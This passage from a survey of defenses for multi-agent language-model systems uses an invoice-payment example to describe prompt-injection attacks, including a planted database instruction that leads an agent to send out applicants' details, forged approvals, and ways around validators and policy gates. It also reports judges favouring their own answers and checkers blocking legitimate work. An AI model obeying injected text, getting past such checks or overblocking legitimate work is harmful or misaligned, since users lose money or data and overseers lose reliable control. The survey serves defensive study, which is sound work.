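In benchmark reruns by other researchers, CaMeL blocked attacks but left most tasks unfinished. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran it on AgentDojo, a common test with office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30.9% of the tasks, compared with 61.9% for an undefended agent. Hu and colleagues gave CaMeL's planner three attempts at each task instead of the usual ten. They put the completion rate in CaMeL's original paper at about 35%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result from its own run, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks.

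Garby and colleagues measured separately how much the rules and the fixed plan reduce task completion. CaMeL completed 67% to 71% of AgentDojo's banking tasks without the rules, depending on the model, and 37.5% with them. Many of these tasks require information flows that the rules forbid.

The fixed plan also reduces how often the system completes its tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any rules on 112 tasks about industrial equipment, in which an orchestrator delegates to four specialized agents. Success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. Most of the failures came from having to plan before seeing any results. An ordinary agent can add a step after an unexpected result, but CaMeL can follow only the paths in its program. In some runs, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for others, and the program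 continued with its original steps.

The loss was smaller, at 13.4 points, for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better planners may foresee more of what could happen, so the older AgentDojo results probably overstate the loss from the fixed plan with current models. However, a better planner does not help when a rule forbids something the task needs.

CaMeL also uses more computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that, on 17 computer-use tasks, CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an undefended agent.

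### When protected agents talk to each other

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent each ran CaMeL separately. They planted an instruction in the database, then asked the system to send a coworker a summary of some job applications. The orchestrator and the database agent kept to their plans. But the orchestrator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted because the orchestrator was its user. The notification agent then also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

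Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any system of this kind with at least two agents and one untrusted source is vulnerable to it for some user requests. The invoice system has the same weakness if a claim in an email can become "the approved price" as it passes between agents.

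The proposed remedy sends instructions and data separately. The receiving agent's planner reads the instructions but sees only labels for the data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests on five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defense, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 0.0% with the new protocol. The protocol also lowered the agents' success on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points. Attacks rarely succeeded even when each agent ran CaMeL separately, so the experiment is better evidence that the flaw exists than of how often it causes harm.

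### Sending numbers, choices and short hints

References and fixed plans work poorly when the next action depends on the content of the outside text. Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined agent send information to the privileged agent only as whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can hold a written instruction. They also limit how many values a message can contain, since a long series of numbers could encode text.

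They tried this on three kinds of task. A shopping agent received two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. A scheduling agent received a list of proposed time slots. A bug-fixing agent received the type of bug, the expected difficulty of the repair, and the files and line numbers that might need changes.

Messages can be restricted further, to a fixed set of answers. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that asks whether a bug report concerns a particular component and accepts only one of three fixed words in reply. A message chosen from n possibilities can carry at most log₂ n bits of information, so this reply can carry at most about 1.6 bits, provided that its timing and any failures reveal nothing else. The protection disappears if the agent also opens the bug report.

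These restrictions keep out instructions but not false information. A dishonest review can still earn a high score, and a misleading bug report can point to the wrong file. Designers also have to know in advance which facts will matter. Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to find a suitable format for bug reports.

Twin Agent, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2026, passes information as short free text instead. An Explore Agent reads everything but cannot take privileged actions, which are reserved for a Safe Agent that does not read the untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a hint up to a fixed length.

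Hu and colleagues write *T* for the trusted text, such as the user's request, *U* for the untrusted text and *I*ₜ for the history of the task up to step *t*. An undefended agent chooses its action *A*ₜ from all three:

*A*ₜ = π(*T*, *U*, *I*ₜ)

The symbol π stands for the way the agent chooses. In Twin Agent, the choice has two parts. The Explore Agent, πₑ, produces a hint *H*ₜ, and the Safe Agent, πₛ, uses the hint in place of the untrusted text:

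*H*ₜ = πₑ(*T*, *U*, *I*ₜ), where the length of *H*ₜ is at most *b*

*A*ₜ = πₛ(*T*, *H*ₜ, *I*ₜ)

*I*ₜ is now the Safe Agent's history, which both agents can see. Because *U* does not appear in the last formula, untrusted text can affect the action only through the current hint or through traces that earlier hints left in the history. The shared history also keeps hints short, since the Explore Agent needs to supply only what the Safe Agent lacks for its next step. In the invoice system, the Explore Agent could report in a hint that the invoice covers 20 of the 40 chairs and that the rest will ship next month. This hint fits within 100 characters and would prevent the mistaken rejection that a bare amount causes.

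A hint can contain an instruction, so Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee. It relies on the observation that successful attacks on strong models tend to be long. Hu and colleagues also use a model to screen each hint for injections and remind the Safe Agent that hints are untrusted.

With hints of up to 200 characters, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of the AgentDojo tasks, about the same as the undefended agent, and cut attack success from 41.5% to 0.1%. On the messaging tasks, however, completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. With hints limited to 100 characters, 3.3% of attacks still succeeded on 60 finance and customer-service tasks, compared with 10.0% or 26.7% without the defense, depending on the model.

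Unlike Cheng and Tsao, Hu and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, on bug-fixing tasks. The attack took complete control of what the Explore Agent passed on, and the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of 232 runs (4.7%). When Hu and colleagues repeated those 11 cases five times each, the attack never succeeded again. Luck evidently played a part, but an attacker who can submit many bug reports can try many times.

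### How channel width affects usefulness

Bug fixing shows the trade-off most clearly, because researchers have tested several kinds of message on it. All the results below come from GPT-5.2 agents working on the same collection of bugs. Jacob and colleagues used 180 bugs and Hu and colleagues used 232, so small differences between the two studies mean little. The attacks were not adaptive.

| What the privileged agent receives | Study | Bugs fixed | Successful attacks |
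|---|---|---|---|
| Full bug report | Jacob and colleagues | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Numbers and fixed choices | Jacob and colleagues | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| Full bug report | Hu and colleagues | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Nothing from the report | Hu and colleagues | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hints of up to 100 characters | Hu and colleagues | 62.5% | 0.0% |

An agent that is told nothing about the bug is secure but useless. Giving it numbers and fixed choices recovers much of the lost performance, and giving it short hints recovers all of it. With numbers and fixed choices, the attack success rate is zero by design, because no instruction can get through. The zero rate for short hints is only a test result, and it rose to 4.7% under the adaptive attack.

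Hu and colleagues also varied the maximum hint length from 50 to 200 characters. As the limit rose, the agent fixed more bugs, and attacks on the Safe Agent succeeded more often. They measured usefulness on only 20 bugs and repeated each attack ten times, so the upward trends are more reliable than the exact shape of the curve. At limits of 50 and 100 characters, the system cost about twice as much to run as an undefended agent.

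How tightly to restrict the retrieval agent's output depends on the task. In Jacob and colleagues' other two cases, allowing only numbers and fixed choices did not measurably reduce task success. The shopping agent succeeded 22.4% of the time with the defense and 21.8% without it, and the meeting agent 91.0% and 90.0%. Attack success fell to zero, from 31.7% for the shopping agent and 63.0% for the meeting agent. A list of time slots contains nearly everything an agent needs to arrange a meeting, whereas a bug report often includes an explanation that no list of files and line numbers can replace.

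### A false account number in a protected plan

All of these designs mainly protect the choice of actions, but a fraudster may not need to change the actions to exploit the invoice system. Suppose the system's plan is to read the invoice, compare the amount with the purchase order and, if they match, pay the account listed on the invoice. The fraudster sends a copy of a real invoice for $4,400 with a different account number. The amount matches, so the system follows its plan exactly and pays the fraudster.

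Hiding the text from the privileged agent does not stop a false account number in a document from redirecting a payment. In the dual LLM design, the agent passes on a label that stands for the false number. A fixed plan already includes the payment. A message limited to numbers can carry an account number, and so can a 100-character hint. An eight-digit account number holds only about 27 bits, far too few for a written instruction but enough to redirect the money. CaMeL tracks where the number came from, so it can stop the payment if it has a rule against paying accounts that come from untrusted documents.

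Garby and colleagues encountered this problem in their own system, which also tracks the source of each value. The attack succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false request. In this system, a plan can mark such content as acceptable. Removing that option blocked the attack but also ruled out legitimate tasks that depend on a file, and with one model the share of tasks completed fell from 75% to 62.5%. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers had encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop.

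A safer design takes the account number from a record that the invoice's sender cannot change. The quarantined agent could choose the supplier from a fixed list, and ordinary code could then look up the account on file. A false invoice might still cause a payment to the wrong supplier, but not to an account the company has never approved. A policy gate in front of the executor could enforce the same restriction. New suppliers and account changes would still need a check that does not rely on the invoice, such as a call to a phone number the company already has.

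## The validation agent: what a second check catches

A validation agent examines a recommendation before the system acts on it. Which errors it catches depends on the kind of check it makes, what it can read, and whether it tends to make the same mistakes as the agents it checks.

### Three kinds of check

A deterministic test is ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same input. The other two kinds of check use a language model, one to judge a recommendation against stated criteria and the other to give a general opinion of it.

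| Kind of check | Example from the invoice system | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic test | Does the invoice add up, and does its total match the purchase order? | Missing fields, wrong sums, records that do not match | Anything no programmer wrote a rule for |
| Model with stated criteria | Does the invoice describe the goods the company ordered? | Problems of meaning, such as a bill for stools when the order was for chairs | Problems outside the criteria, and cases where the model misapplies them |
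| Model giving a general opinion | Does this payment look right? | Problems nobody anticipated | Almost anything, since nobody specified what the model must examine |

*FinVerBench* (2026) compared code with models on a task close to invoice checking, finding errors planted in financial statements. The code raised no false alarms but missed every type of error outside its programmed checks. The models all worked from the same checklist. Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 detectable errors and raised no false alarms on 43 clean statements, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 each reported errors in 41 of those 43. These models are no longer the best available, but the results show that how well a checklist works depends heavily on the model using it.

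Code and models can also work together. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested ways to check whether the numbers in papers written by AI agents matched the records of the experiments. The code and the model, Claude Opus 5.5, were each right about 89% of the numbers they accepted. But the code accepted only 54% of the numbers that human reviewers could trace to the records, while the model accepted 97%. When both accepted a number, they were right in 51 of 52 cases. *Beyond fabrication* recommends letting the code approve what it can and using the model to sort the rest for human review. The model's check was not fully independent, because the model saw only the records that the code's search had selected.

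### Writing criteria from past failures

In *MASRubric*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether specific criteria work better than general ones. They added an auditing agent to a multi-agent system that solves mathematics and programming problems. The auditing agent checked each message before the other agents read it.

The criteria came from the system's own mistakes. A model read the records of failed runs and described each recurring error, the situations in which it arises and a check that would expose it. This produced a bank of 2,000 criteria for mathematics and 2,545 for programming. When the system is running, the auditing agent handles each message as follows:

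1. It retrieves 20 criteria that seem to fit the situation and keeps at most five for mathematics or three for programming.
2. It judges the message against each of them separately.
3. If the message meets at least 60% of the criteria (100% for programming), the auditing agent passes it on.
4. If not, the author of the message receives the objections and tries again, up to three times. The auditing agent withholds a message that still fails.

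Average accuracy in mathematics rose by 1.59 percentage points in a system with a fixed order of agents, and by 2.83 points, from 50.86% to 53.69%, in one where a model chose the next agent. Accuracy on programming tasks rose by 1.74 points. In the second mathematics system, a single general criterion about logical correctness raised accuracy to only 52.35%, and asking agents to review their own work without outside criteria lowered it to 48.89%.

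The 2.83-point gain is less reliable than it looks because it averages nine tests equally, though their sizes differ greatly. More than half of it comes from five more correct answers across two tests of 40 and 30 questions. If every question counted equally, the gain would be about 1.5 points. On the largest test, with 1,319 school-level problems, accuracy did not change.

Checking raised total token use from 76.43 million to 201.22 million, a 2.63-fold increase. The auditing agent itself used 102.19 million of these tokens, about half. Much of that went to checking messages that needed no correction, since 83.3% passed at the first attempt.

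The auditing agent's objections could also be wrong. In a geometry problem, the solver had used the wrong angle to calculate the length of some rounded corners. The agent rejected the answer, but its advice led the solver to use the same angle again and repeat its answer. The agent identified the mistake only in its second round of objections. The experiments used small models with their reasoning mode turned off, so they don't show how much a strong model would gain from the same criteria. Accuracy rose by 3.73 points when Wang and colleagues reused the bank with a somewhat larger model.

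### Sources, summaries and independent records

A validator that sees only a summary can check whether the summary is consistent and whether the recommendation follows from it, but it cannot tell whether the summary is true or what it leaves out, as with the "approved price" that was based on a single email.

If the validator reads the email, the outsider's text may mislead it as it did the recommendation agent, even without a prompt injection. Checking against an independent record, such as the purchase order in the invoice system, is safer because the supplier cannot change the company's own files.

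Evidence of an error helps only if an agent uses it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which examined failures in long tasks, found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. Sometimes the validator should have checked where a claimed fact came from, and sometimes whether the agents were still working on what the user had requested.

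A better model may not choose the right evidence either. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) replaced the verifier model GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra, which no longer rejected work merely because a particular piece of evidence was missing. But both models approved a repaired database after checking it against the agent's own repaired copy, which would match whether or not the repair was correct. Both also rejected a working video program for loading a module that the task had not named. In the invoice system, a validation agent would repeat the database mistake if it checked the proposed amount against the recommendation agent's notes instead of the purchase order.

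### What a validator does to 1,000 invoices

Suppose the company processes 1,000 invoices and the recommendation agent gets 40 of them wrong. The validator catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the 960 correct recommendations.

| | Wrong recommendations | Correct recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Passed | 8 | 912 | 920 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

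The validator cuts the number of errors that get through from 40 to 8, but 48 of its 80 flags are false. If a flag blocks the payment, the system refuses 48 legitimate payments (false denials). If a flag sends the invoice to an employee, the employee will find nothing wrong in 60% of cases and may start approving flagged invoices without looking closely.

False flags outnumber true ones because correct invoices are much more common than incorrect ones. The imbalance gets worse as the recommendation agent improves. If the agent made only four errors in 1,000, the same validator would catch about three of them and still raise about 50 false flags.

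Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of this validator. The validator makes the right decision on 944 of 1,000 invoices, or 94.4%, but one that approved everything would be right 96% of the time and catch no errors.

Real validators can fall far short of an 80% catch rate. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge model-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Human experts had labeled the feedback from six of the models. Most validators accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A validator that caught exactly 25% would let 30 of the 40 wrong invoices through. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest catch rate, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. At those rates, about 19 wrong invoices would pass and about 156 correct ones would be flagged.

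Feedback on a program is harder to check than an invoice total, and newer models may do better. But *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten agents checking their own work on command-line tasks detected only 61% of their wrong solutions on average and repaired about half of those. Together, these averages imply that the agents corrected only about 30% of their errors.

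### Errors that validators share

The 80% catch rate assumes that the validator has some chance of detecting each error. Suppose instead that 20 of the 40 wrong recommendations follow purchase orders that an employee entered incorrectly. The validator approves these payments because they match the purchase orders. It still catches 80% of the other 20 errors, or 16, so 24 errors pass instead of 8, and 48 of the remaining 64 flags are false.

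A second validator doesn't help much if it relies on the same purchase orders. Without the blind spot, a second validator that also caught 80% of errors, independently of the first, would cut the 8 missed errors to between 1 and 2. With the blind spot, about 21 of the 24 missed errors would still pass. In both cases, if either validator could flag an invoice, false flags would almost double, to about 94.

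Errors are correlated when one model is more likely to be wrong on the cases that another gets wrong. One cause is a faulty record, and another is that models learn from similar material in similar ways, so they may misread a correct record in the same way. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions when both were wrong. Across 71 models the average was 60%, while choosing at random among the wrong answers would have given 33%. In a second set of results, from 349 models, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance.

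Models from the same company shared more of these errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they make may be harder for another good model to catch.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found still more agreement among models. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but when most models were wrong, the correct answer was usually outvoted.

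Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed this as a number of independent votes. The formula, in which *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, is:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

*φ* is 0 if the judges' errors are unrelated, in which case nine judges count as nine votes, and 1 if they always err together, in which case nine count as one. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate in meaning, such as whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 2.6.

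All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. The correct answer for each item was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, and a third of the items came from those the annotators disagreed on most, so some of the models' errors were defensible readings. That does not explain the whole result, because Kohli found an equally low number of effective votes on a different task where the panel was far more accurate.

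A panel can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 model-and-prompt combinations to check labels for products sold online. The panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it did better than each of its members. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families, so changing the prompt added less than changing the model family. Del Rosario and colleagues advise giving a verifier a different prompt, persona or model. Of these, changing the model is the best option.

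Asking the same model several times adds the least information. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), repeated votes from Qwen3 models correlated at 0.944 to 0.972. At a correlation of 0.95, three votes provide only as much information as 1.03 independent votes. Votes from MiniMax models were less correlated, at 0.664 to 0.706.

How a system combines several opinions also matters. Majority voting ignores a lone objection, but a validation agent with a veto can act on one. Jain and colleagues found that majority voting among 14 validators caught 19.2% of invalid feedback. Rejecting any feedback that drew at least four objections caught 30.9% while still accepting 95.5% of valid feedback. The improvement was limited because many errors drew fewer than four objections.

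### Checking one's own work

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for using a different model as validator. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge. In each check, a verifier accepted or rejected a solver's answer. They measured the benefit by subtracting the share of all answers that were correct from the share of accepted answers that were correct.

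In the invoice example, 96% of recommendations are correct before the check. Afterward, 912 of the 920 that pass (99.1%) are correct, a gain of 3.1 percentage points. When 20 of the errors are invisible to the check, 912 of the 936 that pass are correct, and the gain falls to 1.4 points.

Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when solver and verifier came from different model families and the smallest when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. One possible reason is that these models had already checked their work, and a similar second check is likely to miss the same mistakes. Qwen3 models showed signs of checking their work in 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

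Models may also favor their own work for reasons unrelated to its correctness. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written them. Counting how often a model preferred its own answer would be a misleading measure of this bias. For example, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges usually ranked that answer first too.

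Ansari and colleagues compared how each model ranked its own answer with how the other models ranked it. If a model ranked its answer third and the others ranked it fifth on average, the bias was two places. All eight models favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria hardly changed the average, and revealing the models' names reduced it by only 0.09 places. In a second test with simulated patient conversations, the bias was about half as large.

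The physicians' review of the answers was incomplete, so the study does not show whether a model ranked its own answer more accurately than the other models did. The study also measured rankings, whereas a validation agent has to accept or reject an answer. A model could rank its own answer too high and still notice a serious mistake in it.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that judges did not favor their own work on a task designed to remove differences in writing style, as long as they did not know who had done it. This suggests that style accounts for much of the bias in longer texts. A payment proposal that contains only an amount, an account and an order number may therefore be less prone to this bias than a written argument for paying. Judges also scored work higher when it was labeled as their own and lower when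 it was labeled as someone else's, even when the labels were false. Hiding who produced a recommendation removes the influence of these labels and has no drawback.

### A pipeline with a compromised validator

So far the validator has been mistaken or biased. An attacker can also take control of it or feed it false information. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested both in a system with four agents:

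- The **Supervisor**, which was ordinary code, passed each task to the others in a fixed order.
- The **Researcher** retrieved a document and summarized it.
- The **Validator** read the summary, without being told where it came from, and approved or rejected the task.
- The **Executor** carried out approved actions on a database built from 1,000 real email records.

Of the 60 tasks, 36 were safe and 24 were unsafe. Safin and colleagues ran each task three times with different random seeds, which made 180 runs for each combination of attack and defense. All the agents that needed a language model used the same version of Google's Gemma 4.

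The defense had two parts. A signed token, valid for one use on one task, showed that an approval had come from the Validator. A separate policy, written in ordinary code, then allowed or blocked the proposed action, regardless of the Validator's decision.

In the first attack, a compromised routine took the Validator's place and approved every task. The defense blocked every unsafe action even though the Validator was still approving them all, whereas all of them went ahead when the defense was absent.

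Safin and colleagues then tested the two parts of the defense separately, with one seed, against an attacker who had the key for signing tokens. The token alone was no better than no defense, because the attacker could sign false approvals. The independent policy stopped every unsafe action without the token, so it accounted for the entire fall from 100% to 0%. The token might still stop an attacker without the key, but they did not test that.

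In the second attack, the retrieved document falsely claimed that someone had already approved the task. No unsafe action went ahead, with or without the defense, because the Validator treated the claim as suspicious and rejected the unsafe tasks. But it also rejected 49.1% of the legitimate tasks with the defense on and 59.3% with it off. The defense did not cause that difference, since it acted only after the Validator had approved a task. The 49.1% figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 28.1% to 70.0%. The published results also don't include a rejection rate for clean documents, so they don't show how many of the rejections the false claim caused.

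Safin and colleagues then added a filter between the Researcher and the Validator, using another call to the same model to remove claims that a task already had approval. The rejection rate for legitimate tasks fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. But without those claims as an obvious warning sign, the Validator approved 3 of the 72 unsafe tasks (4.2%). The policy blocked all three.

The same authors wrote the tasks and the policy. In the main experiment, the policy copied the label that marked each task as safe or unsafe, so the absence of unsafe actions shows only that the code enforced its rules. The authors also wrote a second policy, which listed the permitted actions without using the labels. It let no unsafe action through either, but it agreed with their labels on all 60 tasks, and a real company's rules would not match its tasks so closely. The false approval was also easy to notice. A subtler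 one might have fooled the Validator more often and been harder for the filter to find.

Despite these limits, the experiment helps distinguish a policy check from a check by a second language model. The policy received neither the document nor the Validator's reasons, so neither could mislead it. A second language model reading the same summary would not have had that protection.

### A reported 42% fall in hospital errors

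*From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (Dhar, Singh and Manikonda, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from validation than Wang and colleagues found. It describes a hospital system in which one agent drafts discharge summaries and a critic agent checks that each summary makes clinical sense, that its billing codes match the diagnoses and that its medication list is complete. The paper defines an error as anything that needed substantive correction by a clinician, and reports that the system's error rate was 42% lower than a single agent's.

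The whole result is one sentence that gives neither the number of summaries nor the error rates before and after, so the fall could be from 50% to 29% or from 2% to 1.2%. It also leaves out how the hospitals chose the summaries for comparison and whether the clinicians who judged them knew which had been through the critic. The difference could therefore come from easier cases or more lenient reviewers.

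The rest of the paper raises further doubts. Its abstract describes a prototype tested on synthetic data, with simulated time savings, but its results section describes an 18-month trial in live hospitals. It reports a drop from 32 to 19 minutes, which is 41%, as 7%. All three authors are officers of Instil-IT, the company whose system they describe. A critic agent may well improve discharge summaries, but this figure is too poorly documented to be evidence of how much.

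A better-designed medical test had less favorable results. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) tested six agents on 48 scenarios and compared restricted permissions alone with a combination of fixed rules and a model that checked the agents' work. Some versions of the scenarios included a document altered to mislead the agents, such as a letter that placed a collapsed lung on the wrong side of the body. Even with the rules and the checker, 17.4% of these versions ended in a high-severity error (95% interval: 9.7% to 25.0%).

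The agents also tended to make errors in the same scenarios. With permissions alone, there were 21 scenarios in which no agent made a high-severity error and three in which all six did. The checker also sometimes blocked correct work. In the collapsed-lung scenario, it blocked one agent's summary four times without good reason, and the agent never managed to save it.

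## Permissions and the step from recommendation to execution

A validation agent may approve a bad payment by mistake or because someone deceived it. Whether the money then leaves the company depends on which requests the executor accepts and how much authority each request carries.

### One payment from proposal to receipt

Suppose the chair supplier corrects its invoice to $4,400, which matches the purchase order. Jing designed a sequence of controls for agents that run commands and change files on a computer. Adapted to a payment, the sequence would work as follows:

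1. The recommendation agent fills in a form with fixed fields for the operation, the supplier, the invoice number, the purchase order number and the amount. Ordinary code adds the bank account from the company's records.
2. The policy gate checks the form against its rules and returns one of three results: allow, deny or ask.
3. If the result is "ask", an employee has to approve the payment before a deadline. Silence counts as a refusal.
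4. The gate issues a credential that works once, and only for this exact request.
5. The executor confirms that the request still matches the credential, marks the credential as used and makes the payment.
6. The executor stores a receipt that links the result to the approval.

If the agent sends its request in structured fields, the gate can apply its rules without interpreting language. For example, to block payments above the purchase order total, the gate checks the number in a known field. If the agent sent a sentence instead, another program would have to find the amount in it, and could get it wrong if the wording was unusual.

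A hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from data, ties the credential to the request. In practice, any change to the data changes the hash. If someone changes $4,400 to $44,000 after the approval, the executor calculates a different hash and refuses to pay. Marking the credential as used prevents a second payment of the same invoice.

Jing added both protections after tests exposed gaps. An early version checked the description of an action but not the file that would run. In two of seven tests, a file altered after approval ran and deleted a decoy. After the fix, none of the seven actions ran. Another version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval. Limiting each approval to a single use raised that to 100%. Reviews of the design had found neither flaw.

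### Why authority should shrink at each hand-off

The gate must also identify whose authority a request uses. In their September 2026 review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues sort the parties into five layers. The last column of the table shows what each layer might contribute to the chair payment.

| Layer | In the invoice system | Authority for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The clerk | May ask for this supplier's invoices to be settled |
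| Operator | The company that runs the system | Requires a purchase order for every payment |
| Orchestrator | The agent or code that divides the task | May arrange one payment of up to $4,400 |
| Sub-agent | The retrieval agent, for example | May read this invoice and this supplier's record |
| Tool | The payment service | Makes one payment of $4,400 to the account on file |

A payment must fall within both the clerk's rights and the company's rules. Tools appear in the hierarchy because they carry out actions, but some, such as an email inbox, also bring in text from outsiders.

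Companies usually grant permissions by role. An executor with an accounts-payable role can pay any invoice at any time, which is simple to administer but gives it far more access than it needs for one payment. A task-scoped permission might instead allow one payment of up to $4,400 to the chair supplier, for one purchase order, before the end of the day. If an attacker takes control of the orchestrator during the task, the role permits payments to anyone, while the task-scoped permission limits the loss to one payment to the right supplier. A company can use both, with the role as an outer limit and a short-lived credential for each task.

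Authority should also shrink each time one component delegates work to another. If *S*ₖ is the set of actions that component *k* in the chain may take, the next component's set should fit inside it:

*S*ₖ₊₁ ⊆ *S*ₖ

Each hand-off adds a component that can make mistakes or be deceived, and that often has less information about the original request. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so every identity check passes and the payment service pays. The payment would have failed if the orchestrator had been limited to passing on the read permission it had received.

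It is hard to describe a task precisely enough to set the right permissions for it. "Settle the chair invoice" leaves unclear whether the system may also pay a $60 delivery charge. A narrow permission would block the charge, while a loose one would let an attacker do more. Permissions can also outlast their purpose, as when a payment credential remains valid after a clerk cancels the order.

Surapani and colleagues describe support for the idea that authority should shrink along a chain of agents as "a shared design intuition among a small number of early sources", not a settled consensus. They also compared three agent setups, one of them hypothetical, and found that none narrowed authority from one agent to the next. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, a second agent works under the permissions attached to a role rather than a reduced version of what the user delegated. They rated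 the setups from documentation and did not test running systems.

### How much Jing's controls helped

Jing tested the controls on 313 cases. They comprised 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get round the rules, 31 attempts to misuse approvals and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. Five of the 122 attempts could not have run on any system, so the main results use the other 117. Jing compared eight versions of the system, of which these four show the main steps:

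| Version | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% |
| Fixed rules applied to the text of commands | 43.6% |
| All of the governance controls | 30.8% |
| All of the governance controls and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

A sandbox is a restriction that the operating system places on what a program can reach. It accounts for the entire last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%. The gate's rules can miss an action that takes an unexpected form, but the sandbox still applies when the program tries to carry it out. The nearest equivalent for payments would be a limit the bank enforces on the company's account. Neither a sandbox nor a bank limit requires more than one agent.

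The complete system refused six of the 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1% (95% interval: 5.2% to 22.2%). The gate refused none, but the sandbox blocked six because it allowed changes in a smaller area than the gate did. Some of these false denials might disappear if engineers made the two boundaries match.

The models that Jing merely told to seek approval permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations, but that figure comes from a different sample of cases, so the comparison is rough.

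The 7.7% figure is uncertain, partly because Jing, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, built both the system and the tests. The figure also comes partly from a model of how the sandbox would behave. When Jing reran some of the attacks against the real sandbox, five of the 66 that tested it succeeded (7.6%), but they were not the five that the model had predicted. Turning the sandbox off gives better evidence that it matters, since this allowed 45 of 88 attacks that it had refused.

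Jing counted an action as approved whenever the gate returned "ask", because an agent might be approving its own requests. This makes the results look worse in one respect, since an attentive person would have stopped some of those actions. It may also help explain the complete system's "false allow" rate of 23.0%, which matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations.

### Three gates for a single agent

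A policy gate works the same way whether its requests come from one agent or several. Three recent systems demonstrate gates for single agents, and each bases its decisions on different information.

Progent checks the tool and its arguments. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write a set of rules from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside text. A rule might allow messages to one named colleague, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old rules *P* with the proposed rules *P*′. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the new rules take effect automatically only when

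*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other change needs approval. In tests on AgentDojo, 6% of the updates did.

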